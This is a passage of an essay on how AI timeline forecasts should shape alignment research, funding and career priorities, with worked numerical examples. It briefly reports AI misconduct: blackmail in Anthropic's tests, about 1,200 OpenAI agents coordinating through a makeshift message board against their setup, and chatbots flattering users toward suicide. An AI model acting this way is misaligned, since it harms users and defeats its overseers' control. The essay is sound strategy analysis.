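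Wentworth accepted that the difference between 10 and 100 years might matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. His argument was only about how researchers should use the time they have, so it is compatible with the worked example, in which two extra years raised the chance of success from 44 to 67 percent. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, similarly argues that people campaigning for an indefinite pause have little reason to change their plans with every new forecast.

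The argument depends on the same research being best for every date beyond 18 months. One commenter objected that some projects, such as defining what an agent is, could help enormously but only after a long time, while others, such as better ways of confining an AI, might provide a few extra weeks fairly soon. A researcher choosing between them would want to know the date. Wentworth replied that important theoretical progress mostly comes from solving problems that block many approaches, so it should also produce useful results along the way. His own work on abstraction began as theory about agents, but he thought it might help with interpretability too.

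If Soares is right that some steps take 25 years, this reply doesn't cover them. A 25-year project makes much more sense with forty years left than with ten. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) partly defends such projects by arguing that AIs could later take over research that people had no time to finish. A commenter on that essay adds that somebody would still have to convince the leaders of AI companies that the work was worth pursuing.

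Another commenter on Wentworth's argument, Daniel Paleka, pointed out that the first dangerous models are more likely to resemble current ones if AGI arrives early. Methods for looking inside today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design mattered, but thought people should investigate it directly instead of forecasting dates. This is sensible but hard to do completely, because anything that delays AGI for other reasons, such as a collapse in chip production, also gives new designs more time to appear.

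Wentworth made an exception for cases where takeoff has a real chance of starting within 18 months. He could set the exception aside in 2022 because most forecasters were confident that takeoff wouldn't start that soon. That is harder to do now that Lifland and his colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Commenters had already described what would change in this situation. One suggested paying engineers to build the best current alignment idea into commercial models, which might be wasted effort if AGI were far away. Another recommended learning research engineering rather than starting a research career that would produce nothing for five years. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* accepted most of Wentworth's premises but said AGI might be only five years away. It therefore gave less weight to mentoring and proposed a secure facility where any group could test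 new models.

Wentworth's conclusion still holds up fairly well for day-to-day research. AI has probably shortened the time engineers need to deploy an idea, and Anthropic took only about four months to nearly eliminate blackmail in its tests. If six months is now enough to deploy an idea, many researchers can reasonably keep looking for better ones. His five-year threshold for training people is harder to meet, since several of the forecasts fall within it. Forecasts should therefore influence career decisions more than the choice of the next experiment.

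### How fast the takeoff is

If AI takeoff begins in ten years and reaches superintelligence three months later, researchers have 123 months in total. If it begins in four years and lasts three years, they have only 84 months, but twelve times as long to work with the most relevant systems.

We can compare the two by counting each month of takeoff as worth several earlier months.

| Value of a takeoff month, in earlier months | Ten years, then three months | Four years, then three years |
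|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 84 |
| 2 | 126 | 120 |
| 3 | 129 | 156 |
| 10 | 150 | 408 |

The second future is better if a takeoff month is worth more than about 2.2 earlier months. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which reconstructs OpenAI's strategy as of 2023, gives reasons to think it is. Researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments could respond to dangers they had seen, and people could learn to live with AI while it was still manageable. One commenter guessed that a takeoff month was worth ten earlier ones to alignment researchers.

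*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the opposing view, that researchers can do much of the important work with theory or with old models such as GPT-2. On this view, a month of research during takeoff is worth little more than any other month, and the ten-year future is better. Both views could be right about different kinds of research. A stronger AI agent helps a lot when testing how well agents follow instructions, but it may help very little in finding a theory of goals.

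In its strategy, OpenAI argued controversially that the value of late time might make it safer to start early and go slowly, since chips that accumulate during a delay could make the takeoff faster. A commenter estimated that an early six-month pause would mean three fewer months later on, assuming that better hardware and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. The pause would then do more harm than good if late months were worth more than twice as much as early ones.

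OpenAI also expected companies to coordinate more easily while there were only a few leading ones, all Western. Amodei now puts Chinese models only 6 to 12 months behind, which weakens that reason. Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have much more control over when they build the next model than over how quickly it will improve its successors.

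Recent work suggests that takeoff could be fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. Better AI would add to the research workforce, but new improvements would get harder to find. They compare these two effects using a number called the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, the effect of the growing workforce is stronger and progress speeds up. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If the number stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Researchers would then have about five weeks to study advances that now take a year to appear.

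However, the data are limited, and other constraints could prevent or slow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that if experiments need more computing power as models grow, software improvements alone probably can't produce one. Training runs can also take three months or more.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of takeoff have neglected this last limit. He calls the time an AI system takes to produce its successor the generation time. If it is always three months, four generations take a year, however large the improvements are. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, the four take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 5.625 months, and even an unlimited number would fit into six months. Ord shows that capability can shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the generation time rapidly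 approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the generation time doesn't fall in this way. For example, if capability A increases at a rate of A × log(A), it eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

This gives regulators a way to lengthen a takeoff without first delaying its start. If they required three months of testing between generations, the four generations in the example would take at least a year, and researchers would get to study each one. Ord worries that without restrictions, self-improvement would make the jumps between models too large for people to learn from intermediate models.

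### Whether developers use the results

In the original worked example, alignment counted as finished only once developers were using it. To see how much adoption matters, suppose A instead measures only the time needed to finish the methods, and its values stay the same. If developers use finished methods in half of cases, the chance of success falls from 44 percent to 22 percent.

| | Developers use finished methods 50% of the time | Developers use them 90% of the time |
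|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 22% | 40% |
| Two more years | 33% | 60% |

With use at its starting rate of 50 percent, two more years raise the chance of success from 22 to 33 percent, as much as raising use to 75 percent would. Raising use to 90 percent with no extra time gives 40 percent. Each improvement adds more when combined with the other, because methods help only if they exist and people use them.

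More time also helps with adoption if developers are willing to use the methods but slow to do so. If they always adopt a finished method but take three and a half years to do it, the chance of success is again 22 percent, because only the two combinations with the widest margins still succeed. But in this case two more years raise the chance to 44 percent, because developers can use the time to finish adopting the methods. If they refuse a method because it makes their product slower or more expensive, waiting won't change their minds.

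In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) explains why they might refuse. Safety is expensive, for example when a company keeps people involved in decisions that AI could make faster. It is also a common good, because a company that reduces the risk of human extinction pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* found that companies had published few or no papers on several kinds of safety research and had little incentive to do more. One of these was the safety of many AIs interacting, which mattered in the Hugging Face attack. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board.

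The adoption figures in the table are also harder to reach than they look. If any of five developers could cause a catastrophe, all five have to use the methods. If each has a 90 percent chance of using them, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require a chance of about 98 percent for each developer.

Nobody has measured how often companies would use a finished alignment method, but their record with easier commitments is mixed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Writing a policy costs much less than delaying a product, which using an alignment method might require.

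Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, gave more direct evidence in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He described three failures from 2025 and early 2026. A version of ChatGPT flattered users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let people make fake nude images of others. Casper says that by the end of 2023, researchers understood how to prevent all three. Because he chose these examples, we can't use them to estimate how often companies apply what researchers know, but they do show that well-known companies sometimes fail to apply it for two years or more.

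### Casper's case against aligning superintelligence

Casper supports slowing AI development, perhaps tenfold, and would welcome an international treaty. He would slow development partly by taxing AI companies, regulating them more heavily and making them liable for harm. But he told Shapira that he would probably also stop research on getting superhuman systems to do what their creators want, including scalable oversight and automated alignment research. He would keep research that removes dangerous abilities from models, which he does himself.

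Casper calls himself "anti-timelines" because he doesn't expect one decisive moment after which people will be safe. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which were especially dangerous in the 1960s but remain a threat. In a 2025 essay, he argued that engineers have practically solved "nuclear alignment", since bombs and power stations reliably do what their users want, and that the remaining danger comes from the users and their institutions. He expects AI safety to be a permanent job of this kind, and puts the chance of an extinction-scale AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent.

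Casper objects to alignment research mainly because it mostly prevents accidents by careful people. He guesses that for every catastrophe of that kind, 10 or 100 would come from people who were careless or wanted to cause harm. His favourite example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in April 2022 with strong safeguards. He has found no evidence that any online community regularly used it for sexual deepfakes. Four months after its release, another developer released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download and whose training images included pornography. People could then make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, even though DALL-E 2 remained safe.

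He also thinks alignment research gives companies an excuse. They can build whatever they planned and point to the research as proof that they are responsible, without answering questions about their own power.

Casper's most unusual objection uses the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people used them more. Safer AI might similarly encourage companies to deploy much more of it. If companies make ten deployments, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 10 percent. If alignment halves the risk of each deployment but companies then make thirty, the total rises to about 14 percent. Casper considers an effect of this size plausible, but he has no measurement of it.

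The best reply came from Steven Byrnes in the comments on the 2025 essay. He thinks people have to either never build superintelligence, or both invent adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone follows them. He compares this to research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories don't take the strictest precautions, but inventing those precautions was still worthwhile. One group can improve the precautions while another campaigns for laboratories to use them. In the worked example, raising adoption to 90 percent would achieve nothing without finished methods to adopt.

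Casper agreed that strict laboratory precautions are worth having, but said he objected to how much the leading companies concentrate on alignment. He also said existing methods are more likely than not already good enough. Byrnes considered this a separate claim and strongly disagreed with it. Shapira disagreed for a different reason. Casper expects people to survive most mistakes and correct them, while Shapira expects a mistake with superintelligence to be final. If Shapira is right, even a perfectly careful company could cause a catastrophe with the methods it has now.

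Another commenter doubted that the struggle would be permanent, because within a few decades AI systems would probably be much more capable than people and able to solve today's coordination problems. People would then probably no longer have much influence over the outcome. On this view, much of the task is to make sure those systems are aligned before people hand over control.

Casper's worry about the Jevons paradox is also weakest if the limits he wants are adopted. If a treaty or law limits what companies may build, they can't respond to safer methods by building much more. The worry is a good reason to set such limits before announcing that alignment is nearly solved, but it gives little reason to stop the research once the limits are in place.

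### When extra time decides the outcome

Time matters most when alignment research makes steady progress, developers use the results, and much of the work must be done in sequence, so that extra researchers can't replace extra years. Wentworth's argument doesn't change this, because a researcher following the same plan can get much further in thirty years than in ten.

Alignment research doesn't need extra time if the problem is easy. If alignment took one year in every case in the worked example, it would be ready even on the two-year timeline. Casper's view of existing methods is close to this.

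Extra time would also be useless if alignment were too hard. If it took at least 30 years, ten more years would not be enough, because the longest timeline would still be only 25 years. *We're not ready* warns that even decades might not be enough to prepare. A permanent halt could still protect people in this case, but not by helping researchers finish.

Incentives can block success even when the research goes well. If developers used finished methods only 5 percent of the time, two more years would raise the chance of success from about 2 percent to about 3 percent. It would be better to spend the two years passing laws that required developers to use the methods.

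## How to set priorities when the arrival date is uncertain

Someone who knew that dangerous AI was a year away would spend that year differently from someone who knew it was twenty years away. Nobody knows the date, so researchers and funders have to choose between projects that would be useful on different timelines.

### The decision rule

For work meant to prevent an AI takeover, we can score each possible arrival date separately by multiplying three numbers:

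priority = probability of the scenario × value of the future if there is no takeover × reduction in takeover risk

The reduction is in percentage points, so lowering the risk from 30 to 28 percent counts as two. The last two numbers multiplied together are the project's leverage, or the good it would do if that scenario came true. Many projects would help in more than one scenario, and their total score is the sum of their scores in each scenario.

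People arguing about timelines tend to use the first and third numbers and leave out the second. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mostly argues for including it. Preventing a takeover is worth more if people would then build a good future than if a dictator would seize power the following year.

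On a scale where 1 is a future close to the best possible, one of the note's two estimators values the future at 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and at 0.27 if that happens by the end of 2035. Suppose we give the 2027 scenario a probability of 20 percent and the 2035 scenario 40 percent. Each percentage point of risk reduction is then worth 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.042 in the first and 0.40 × 0.27 = 0.108 in the second, so work aimed at 2027 is the better choice only if it cuts risk by more than about 2.6 times as much as work aimed at 2035.

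Most of that factor comes from the probabilities. If the two futures were equally valuable, the factor would still be 2. If the probabilities were 50 percent for 2027 and 25 percent for 2035, which is closer to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, work aimed at 2027 would be the better choice even if it cut the risk only two-thirds as much as work aimed at 2035.

### Forethought's three scenarios

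If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to do it, in a world much like the present one. Progress would be very fast and come mainly from better software. Governments would have signed no binding agreements on the most powerful AI. People working on AI safety would have plenty of money, partly from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

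By 2035, the leading AI developer would probably still be American, though it might be a different company or a government project. There is a substantial chance it would be Chinese. Businesses and governments would have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. The safety field would have had twenty years to work out a strategy, but it might struggle to spend its money well if the field was crowded or the important projects were in China.

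Longer timelines have several advantages. Takeoff would probably be slower, so institutions would get more warning. Society would also have 8 to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and institutional design. But the world would spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power war before it had superintelligence to help prevent them, and authoritarian governments would be more likely to control the outcome.

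The note's two estimators, Mia and Will, turned these considerations into four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the dangers in the rows above it not having happened.

| Chance of | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
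| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **All four (product)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

Extreme concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would, after careful thought, want something close to the best future. The fourth row covers what could still go wrong, such as people locking in their values too early or failing to make deals with others who want different things.

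Two of the products in the table differ from those in the note. The note gives 0.14 for Mia's 2045 scenario, but her four entries multiply to about 0.157. It gives 0.043 for Will's 2045 scenario, where the product is 0.042. With the correction, Mia's 2035 future is about 1.75 times as valuable as her 2045 one, instead of 1.93 times. Mia and Will both still rank 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 third, although Will's last two are almost equal.

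Will's numbers are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he thinks few people have good enough values. This matters less when we compare scenarios, because anything that lowers all their values by the same proportion cancels out. By Mia's estimates, the 2035 future is about 1.3 times as valuable as the 2027 one. By Will's, it is about 1.5 times as valuable.

The comparison is more sensitive to assumptions about China. Mia puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over every other country at 10, 30 and 50 percent in the three scenarios, and she thinks half of those cases would lead to extreme concentration of power. For the United States, she gives 85, 55 and 35 percent, with a coup risk in those cases of 22, 10 and 7 percent. American coups therefore add about 19 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration in the 2027 scenario, and Chinese dominance adds 5. In the 2045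 scenario, they add about 2 and 25. If only 30 percent of the Chinese cases led to extreme concentration, this risk would be lower in the 2045 scenario than in the 2027 one, though Mia's overall ranking would stay the same.

Forethought admits that the same two people might have ranked 2027 first if they had estimated on a different day. Choosing a career because of the difference between 0.21 and 0.27 would be a mistake. A reader who knows nothing about the relative value of these futures could reasonably treat them as equal and focus on the other two numbers.

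### Neglect and growing resources

The usual argument for working on early scenarios is that fewer people will have time to work on them. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this precise in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is to within a factor of a hundred, we treat the chance of solving it as rising with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. One extra researcher-year adds to that chance in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline. If the early scenario will get a tenth as much work as the late one, each extra researcher-year spent on it adds ten times as much.

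He compared AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using this formula:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total late work ÷ total early work)

Relevance measures how useful today's work would turn out to be. Work on a distant problem may be less useful because it is hard to see what the problem will need. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

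The estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones together gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. The formula also assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later, although a good paper or a new course can bring people into the field.

Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially, mostly because of the work already done. Raising the total by 1 percent today then keeps it 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase is worth the same whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000, so an early deadline no longer makes extra work more valuable. The value of a year of work instead depends on how much work the problem has already received, because a year is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that late scenarios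 had received three times as much work as early ones, which favours work on early scenarios by a factor of 3. But his colleagues also thought early AI much less likely, and the formula gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours work on late scenarios.

He expected the truth to be between the two models. The direct results of research favour the early scenario, while recruitment and movement-building favour the late one. This is close to Ord's advice on when labour is most useful.

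Resources grow as well. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by about 10 to 25 percent a year. Nine more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. But if a donor's money and total spending on the problem both grew fivefold, the donor's share would stay the same. Waiting is worthwhile mainly when a donor's resources grow faster than everyone else's, or when better opportunities appear. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to spend much more on takeover risk if timelines are long, which would make extra money less valuable in those scenarios.

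### Advice for researchers, funders and people working on other problems

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. If timelines are short, there is more risk to reduce and fewer people can reduce it in time, and experienced people already know enough to be useful. These advantages could easily outweigh a 30 to 50 percent difference in the value of the future.

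That advice is from January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and it is now about one year away. The AI Futures Project considers the scenario more likely than it did then, but there is less that anyone can still do about it. Someone already working on a problem such as monitoring AI agents inside a company might be able to do a great deal in a year. But someone who would need six months to find a job and another six to learn it would barely reduce the risk in 2027, so the higher probability adds little to the value of their work on that scenario.

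Funders should think more about 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time, because new organisations need staff and new researchers need training. A slower takeoff could also give funders a long period in which to fund safety research by AI systems. Finding a second good human researcher may take months, but a funder could pay for a thousand copies of a good AI researcher straight away.

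However, a funder can plan for 2035 and still spend much of its money sooner. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single fund that can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and can invest the rest. Cook and Corlouer looked for the spending plan that gave the best chance of the fund's work being enough when AGI arrived, weighting each possible arrival year by its probability. Under the best plans, the fund mostly spent between 5 and 35 percent of its money each year, while the AI safety community at the time was spending at most 3 percent.

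With a median arrival date of 2040 and alignment of medium difficulty, the best plan spent about 12 percent of the fund's money a year. If its investments grew by 8.5 percent a year, the fund would still have about two-thirds of its money after nine years, so it could support work now and keep a large reserve. These percentages are rough, since Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's roughly 40 inputs. The model also mostly ignores research funded by others, which he and his coauthor consider its biggest weakness.

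The advice changes again for people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, for example by making coups harder or by helping people reason together. Their work only matters if there is no takeover, so they need a different formula:

priority = probability of the scenario × chance of avoiding takeover × improvement in the future's value

If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50 percent in the 2027 scenario and 80 percent in the 2045 one, the same improvement is worth 60 percent more in 2045. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on preventing it and developers will have more time to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. One good reason for doubt, which Forethought mentions, is that today's kind of model may be unusually easy to align.

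Forethought tentatively recommends that these people focus on scenarios more than ten years away. This is the least certain part of its advice, since it can't tell whether they could achieve more or less in those scenarios. They would understand the problems better, but they would probably have less influence. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or know people who do, but they would find it much harder to get a government project to listen to them, especially a Chinese one.

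### Choosing a planning date

A project finished exactly at the median forecast for AI's arrival would be too late half the time. Most people would still prefer to plan for one date, most often the median, because scoring every scenario is a lot of work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

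The most likely period can be just as misleading. Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, by American presidential term. It gave transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Someone who planned only for the next term would be ignoring 65 percent of the probability.

A more cautious planner might use the date by which AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, reasoning that nobody should accept a higher chance of being unprepared for a catastrophe. In Ord's distribution, that date is early 2029. If developers need 18 months to build and test a new method, as Wentworth assumed, researchers would have to finish by autumn 2027.

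This is a sensible deadline for preparations that are cheap and essential, such as plans for shutting down a misbehaving model. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when making security policy, because having no way to evaluate a dangerous model when it arrives is much worse than developing the evaluation too early. They also warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution, since people can always cite a small chance of catastrophe to defend the next expense. Money spent on precautions can't be spent on anything else, and rules written in a hurry may favour large companies or block useful defensive technology.

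Planning everything around the 10 percent date would be a mistake. Ord would have to abandon any project that takes more than three years, even though he thinks such a project has a 90 percent chance of having time to finish. When he was considering writing another book, he estimated that it would need about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI had a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner. The risk of being too late therefore removed only about a fifth of the book's expected value. For someone who thinks AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years, that risk would remove more than half, so the book would have to be very good to be worth writing.

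The third rule is to plan for the median date among futures in which alignment succeeds. *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a short forum post, tentatively accepts this rule. The post gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, but a plan based on successful futures would assume about 30 years. Most of the difference is extra time that people gain by agreeing not to build AGI or by using a limited but aligned AI. The post estimates that people gain more than five years this way in over 80 percent of successful futures.

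Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 20, and alignment has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Few people can help in the 5-year case, so one more team would make a bigger difference there, even though success is less likely.

| | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that alignment succeeds | 10% | 50% |
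| Chance with one more team on this scenario | 14% | 51% |
| Share of all successful futures, without the team | 17% | 83% |
| Gain in the overall chance of success from the team | 2 points | 0.5 points |

The team would do four times as much good on the 5-year scenario as on the 20-year scenario. A planner who looked only at successful futures would choose the 20-year scenario, because it contains 83 percent of them, but success is common there mostly for reasons unrelated to the team.

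Readers can also easily mistake "if we succeed, we will probably have had 30 years" for "we will probably have 30 years". The example gives no reason to think AGI is less likely to arrive in five years. This mistake is especially dangerous when the extra years depend on an agreement, because if everyone just did research suited to a 30-year timeline, nobody would negotiate that agreement. The post avoids the mistake and says that gaining time remains urgent, but many readers would apply its rule less carefully.

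One commenter suggested concentrating instead on futures where humanity only just succeeds or only just fails, as a campaigner would concentrate on close elections. This is much nearer to the decision rule. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Where the chance is 50 percent, a little more preparation adds about five times as much to it as where the chance is 5 percent. But nobody can say which arrival dates would make the outcome close. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will expect it to be closest on short timelines, while someone who thinks alignment is very hard will expect it to be closest if AI arrives decades from now.

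### Which work suits which horizon

Some projects take longer than others to produce results. The table below uses invented figures for how many percentage points each of four projects would take off the risk of takeover in each scenario. The scores use Mia's values for the future and are multiplied by 100. The first column of scores uses probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent for the three scenarios, and the second uses 50, 25 and 25 percent.

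| Project | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Score, 20/40/40 | Score, 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying techniques that are ready now | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 12.2 |
| Training new researchers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Basic theory | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Building institutions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.0 |

With the first set of probabilities, the three slower projects are slightly better than applying ready techniques. With the second, applying ready techniques is about twice as good as any of the slower projects. People who disagree only about the arrival date could therefore choose different projects to do next.

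Forethought gives several examples of work that suits one timeline much better than another. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Teaching school and university students about AI safety is much more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the students need time to finish their education. Supporting a candidate for a state legislature might help once that person has risen to national office. Helping to build a strong safety field in China would take many years, and China is more likely to be in the lead if timelines are longer.

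Ord's examples of work that takes a long time to pay off also include founding organisations, starting research fields, writing books and changing careers. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and he thinks founding it did thousands of times as much good as donating on his own. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he had no idea what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. Most new organisations do much less well than these famous successes, but projects like these can't succeed without a long time to grow.

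A longer horizon also changes how people should do their work. By 2035, different companies may be leading, and the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections. Ord therefore advises people planning for that world not to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge today. They should also avoid predictions that will discredit them if AI arrives later than expected. A researcher planning for AI to arrive within a year has more reason to learn exactly how today's leading companies work.

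Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger case for slow work in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks AGI still needs several major ideas about intelligence, and that such ideas come from a small number of exceptional thinkers, often one after another. He gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median date of around 2075, though he joked about how little these numbers were worth. His forecast looks much later than most current ones.

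His other reason doesn't depend on those dates. He expects alignment to be so hard that if AGI arrives within five years, everyone will die whatever researchers do. If he is right, no work can reduce the risk in the early scenario, so that scenario scores zero however likely it is. He would like many more people to work on things that could help in 20 or 50 years. He suggests, for example, making people more intelligent, because cleverer people might solve an alignment problem that is too hard for us. In that case, he argues, having such people a year sooner would be almost as good as having AGI a year later.

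The weak point of this argument is the claim that nothing can help in the early scenario. If extra work could lower the risk there by even half a percentage point, that work would be competitive again if the early scenario were probable enough. Giving up on the near future is also rarely the best strategy in Cook and Corlouer's model. When AGI is likely to come soon, saving resources for later is best only under special conditions, such as a very low chance of success now that would rise steeply after a few decades of work. Still, focusing on later scenarios is good advice for people who really can't contribute within five years, since working on basic theory that matures in 2045 is a better use of their time than worrying about 2027.

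### Spreading effort across a field

Benson-Tilsen also noticed that a field can neglect slow work even if everyone has the right forecast. Suppose ten funders agree that AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Each compares a fast project with a slow one, sees that the fast one is more likely to matter, and pays for it. All the money goes to fast projects, although everyone agrees there is a 30 percent chance of needing the slow ones. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders conclude that there are no good ones.

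Funding only fast work would be a mistake because returns diminish. The tenth grant for fast work adds much less than the first, while the first grant for slow work would add a lot. If returns are logarithmic and equally steep for both, the best split matches the probabilities. With a 70% chance of early arrival, seven of ten funders would back fast projects and three would back slow ones.

When the scenarios also differ in value, the best share of effort for each is proportional to its probability times its value. With probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent and Mia's estimates, about 20 percent of the field's effort should go to the 2027 scenario, 51 percent to 2035 and 30 percent to 2045. A field that picked only the highest-scoring scenario would put everything into 2035. These shares are only a starting point, because the calculation treats each project as useful in only one scenario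 and leaves out how much more some people can do in one scenario than in another.

An individual also has to know what everyone else is working on. If 60 percent of the field is already preparing for AI to arrive in 2027 and the best share is 20 percent, the next person should probably work on something slower, even if they think 2027 is the most important date. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected people avoided early scenarios because they didn't want to look silly if AI failed to arrive. Ord now suspects the opposite may have happened among people who work on AI risk full-time. He thinks they already guard heavily against early AI and may have begun to bet on it, though he says it is hard to know what the whole field is working on. He still wants governments, universities and charities to do much more about early AI.

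Individuals don't need to divide their time in the same proportions as the field. An engineer might be able to produce three units of ready-to-use safety work a year or one unit of theory, and a theorist the reverse. If both split their time equally, together they produce two units of each kind. If each does what they are good at, they produce three of each. Wiblin (2026), summarising an interview with Ord, writes that the best approach is to specialise within a balanced portfolio, and that the mistake is to treat one horizon as certain while everyone else makes the same bet.

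### Work that stays useful if the forecast is wrong

Some work is useful for almost any arrival date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to evaluate AI systems, track what the systems can do and set up forums for international coordination. This work doesn't depend on one design of AI, so it should stay useful even if a new approach replaces today's models. They contrast it with strategies that only make sense on one timeline, such as strict safety requirements that take effect soon, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers. Governments can still use such strategies, but they should say which date they are assuming and review the decision as evidence comes in.

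Research meant for a short timeline can keep some of its value if AI arrives late. Forethought points out that the people doing it form a research community that can later move on to other problems. But some long-term work has to start now to be ready on time, so the field can't keep putting it off.

Some kinds of work keep their value longer than others. Cook and Corlouer assumed that AI safety research loses about 3 percent of its value each year, so half would remain after 23 years. They assumed that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years, as companies fall behind and new ones appear. Both figures are guesses, but it is plausible that influence fades much faster than research. A good relationship with the safety team at a leading company could be extremely useful in 2027 but worthless in 2045, when the company may no longer exist.

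A better forecast would help people set priorities, but often by less than they expect. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to compare a funder who expected AGI around 2027 with one who expected it around 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date and correctly switched to the earlier one raised the chance of success by about 40 percent in relative terms. Switching correctly in the other direction raised it by about 20 percent. If alignment was hard, though, funders gained most when they had been confident in short timelines and learned that they were wrong, because they would otherwise have spent their money too early.

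Changing the probability of short timelines by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference to the best plan. For someone who started out unsure, even a change from 40 to 60 percent made little difference. People who are uncertain therefore don't need to revise their plans after every new forecast, while people who are very sure of a date have good reason to check it.

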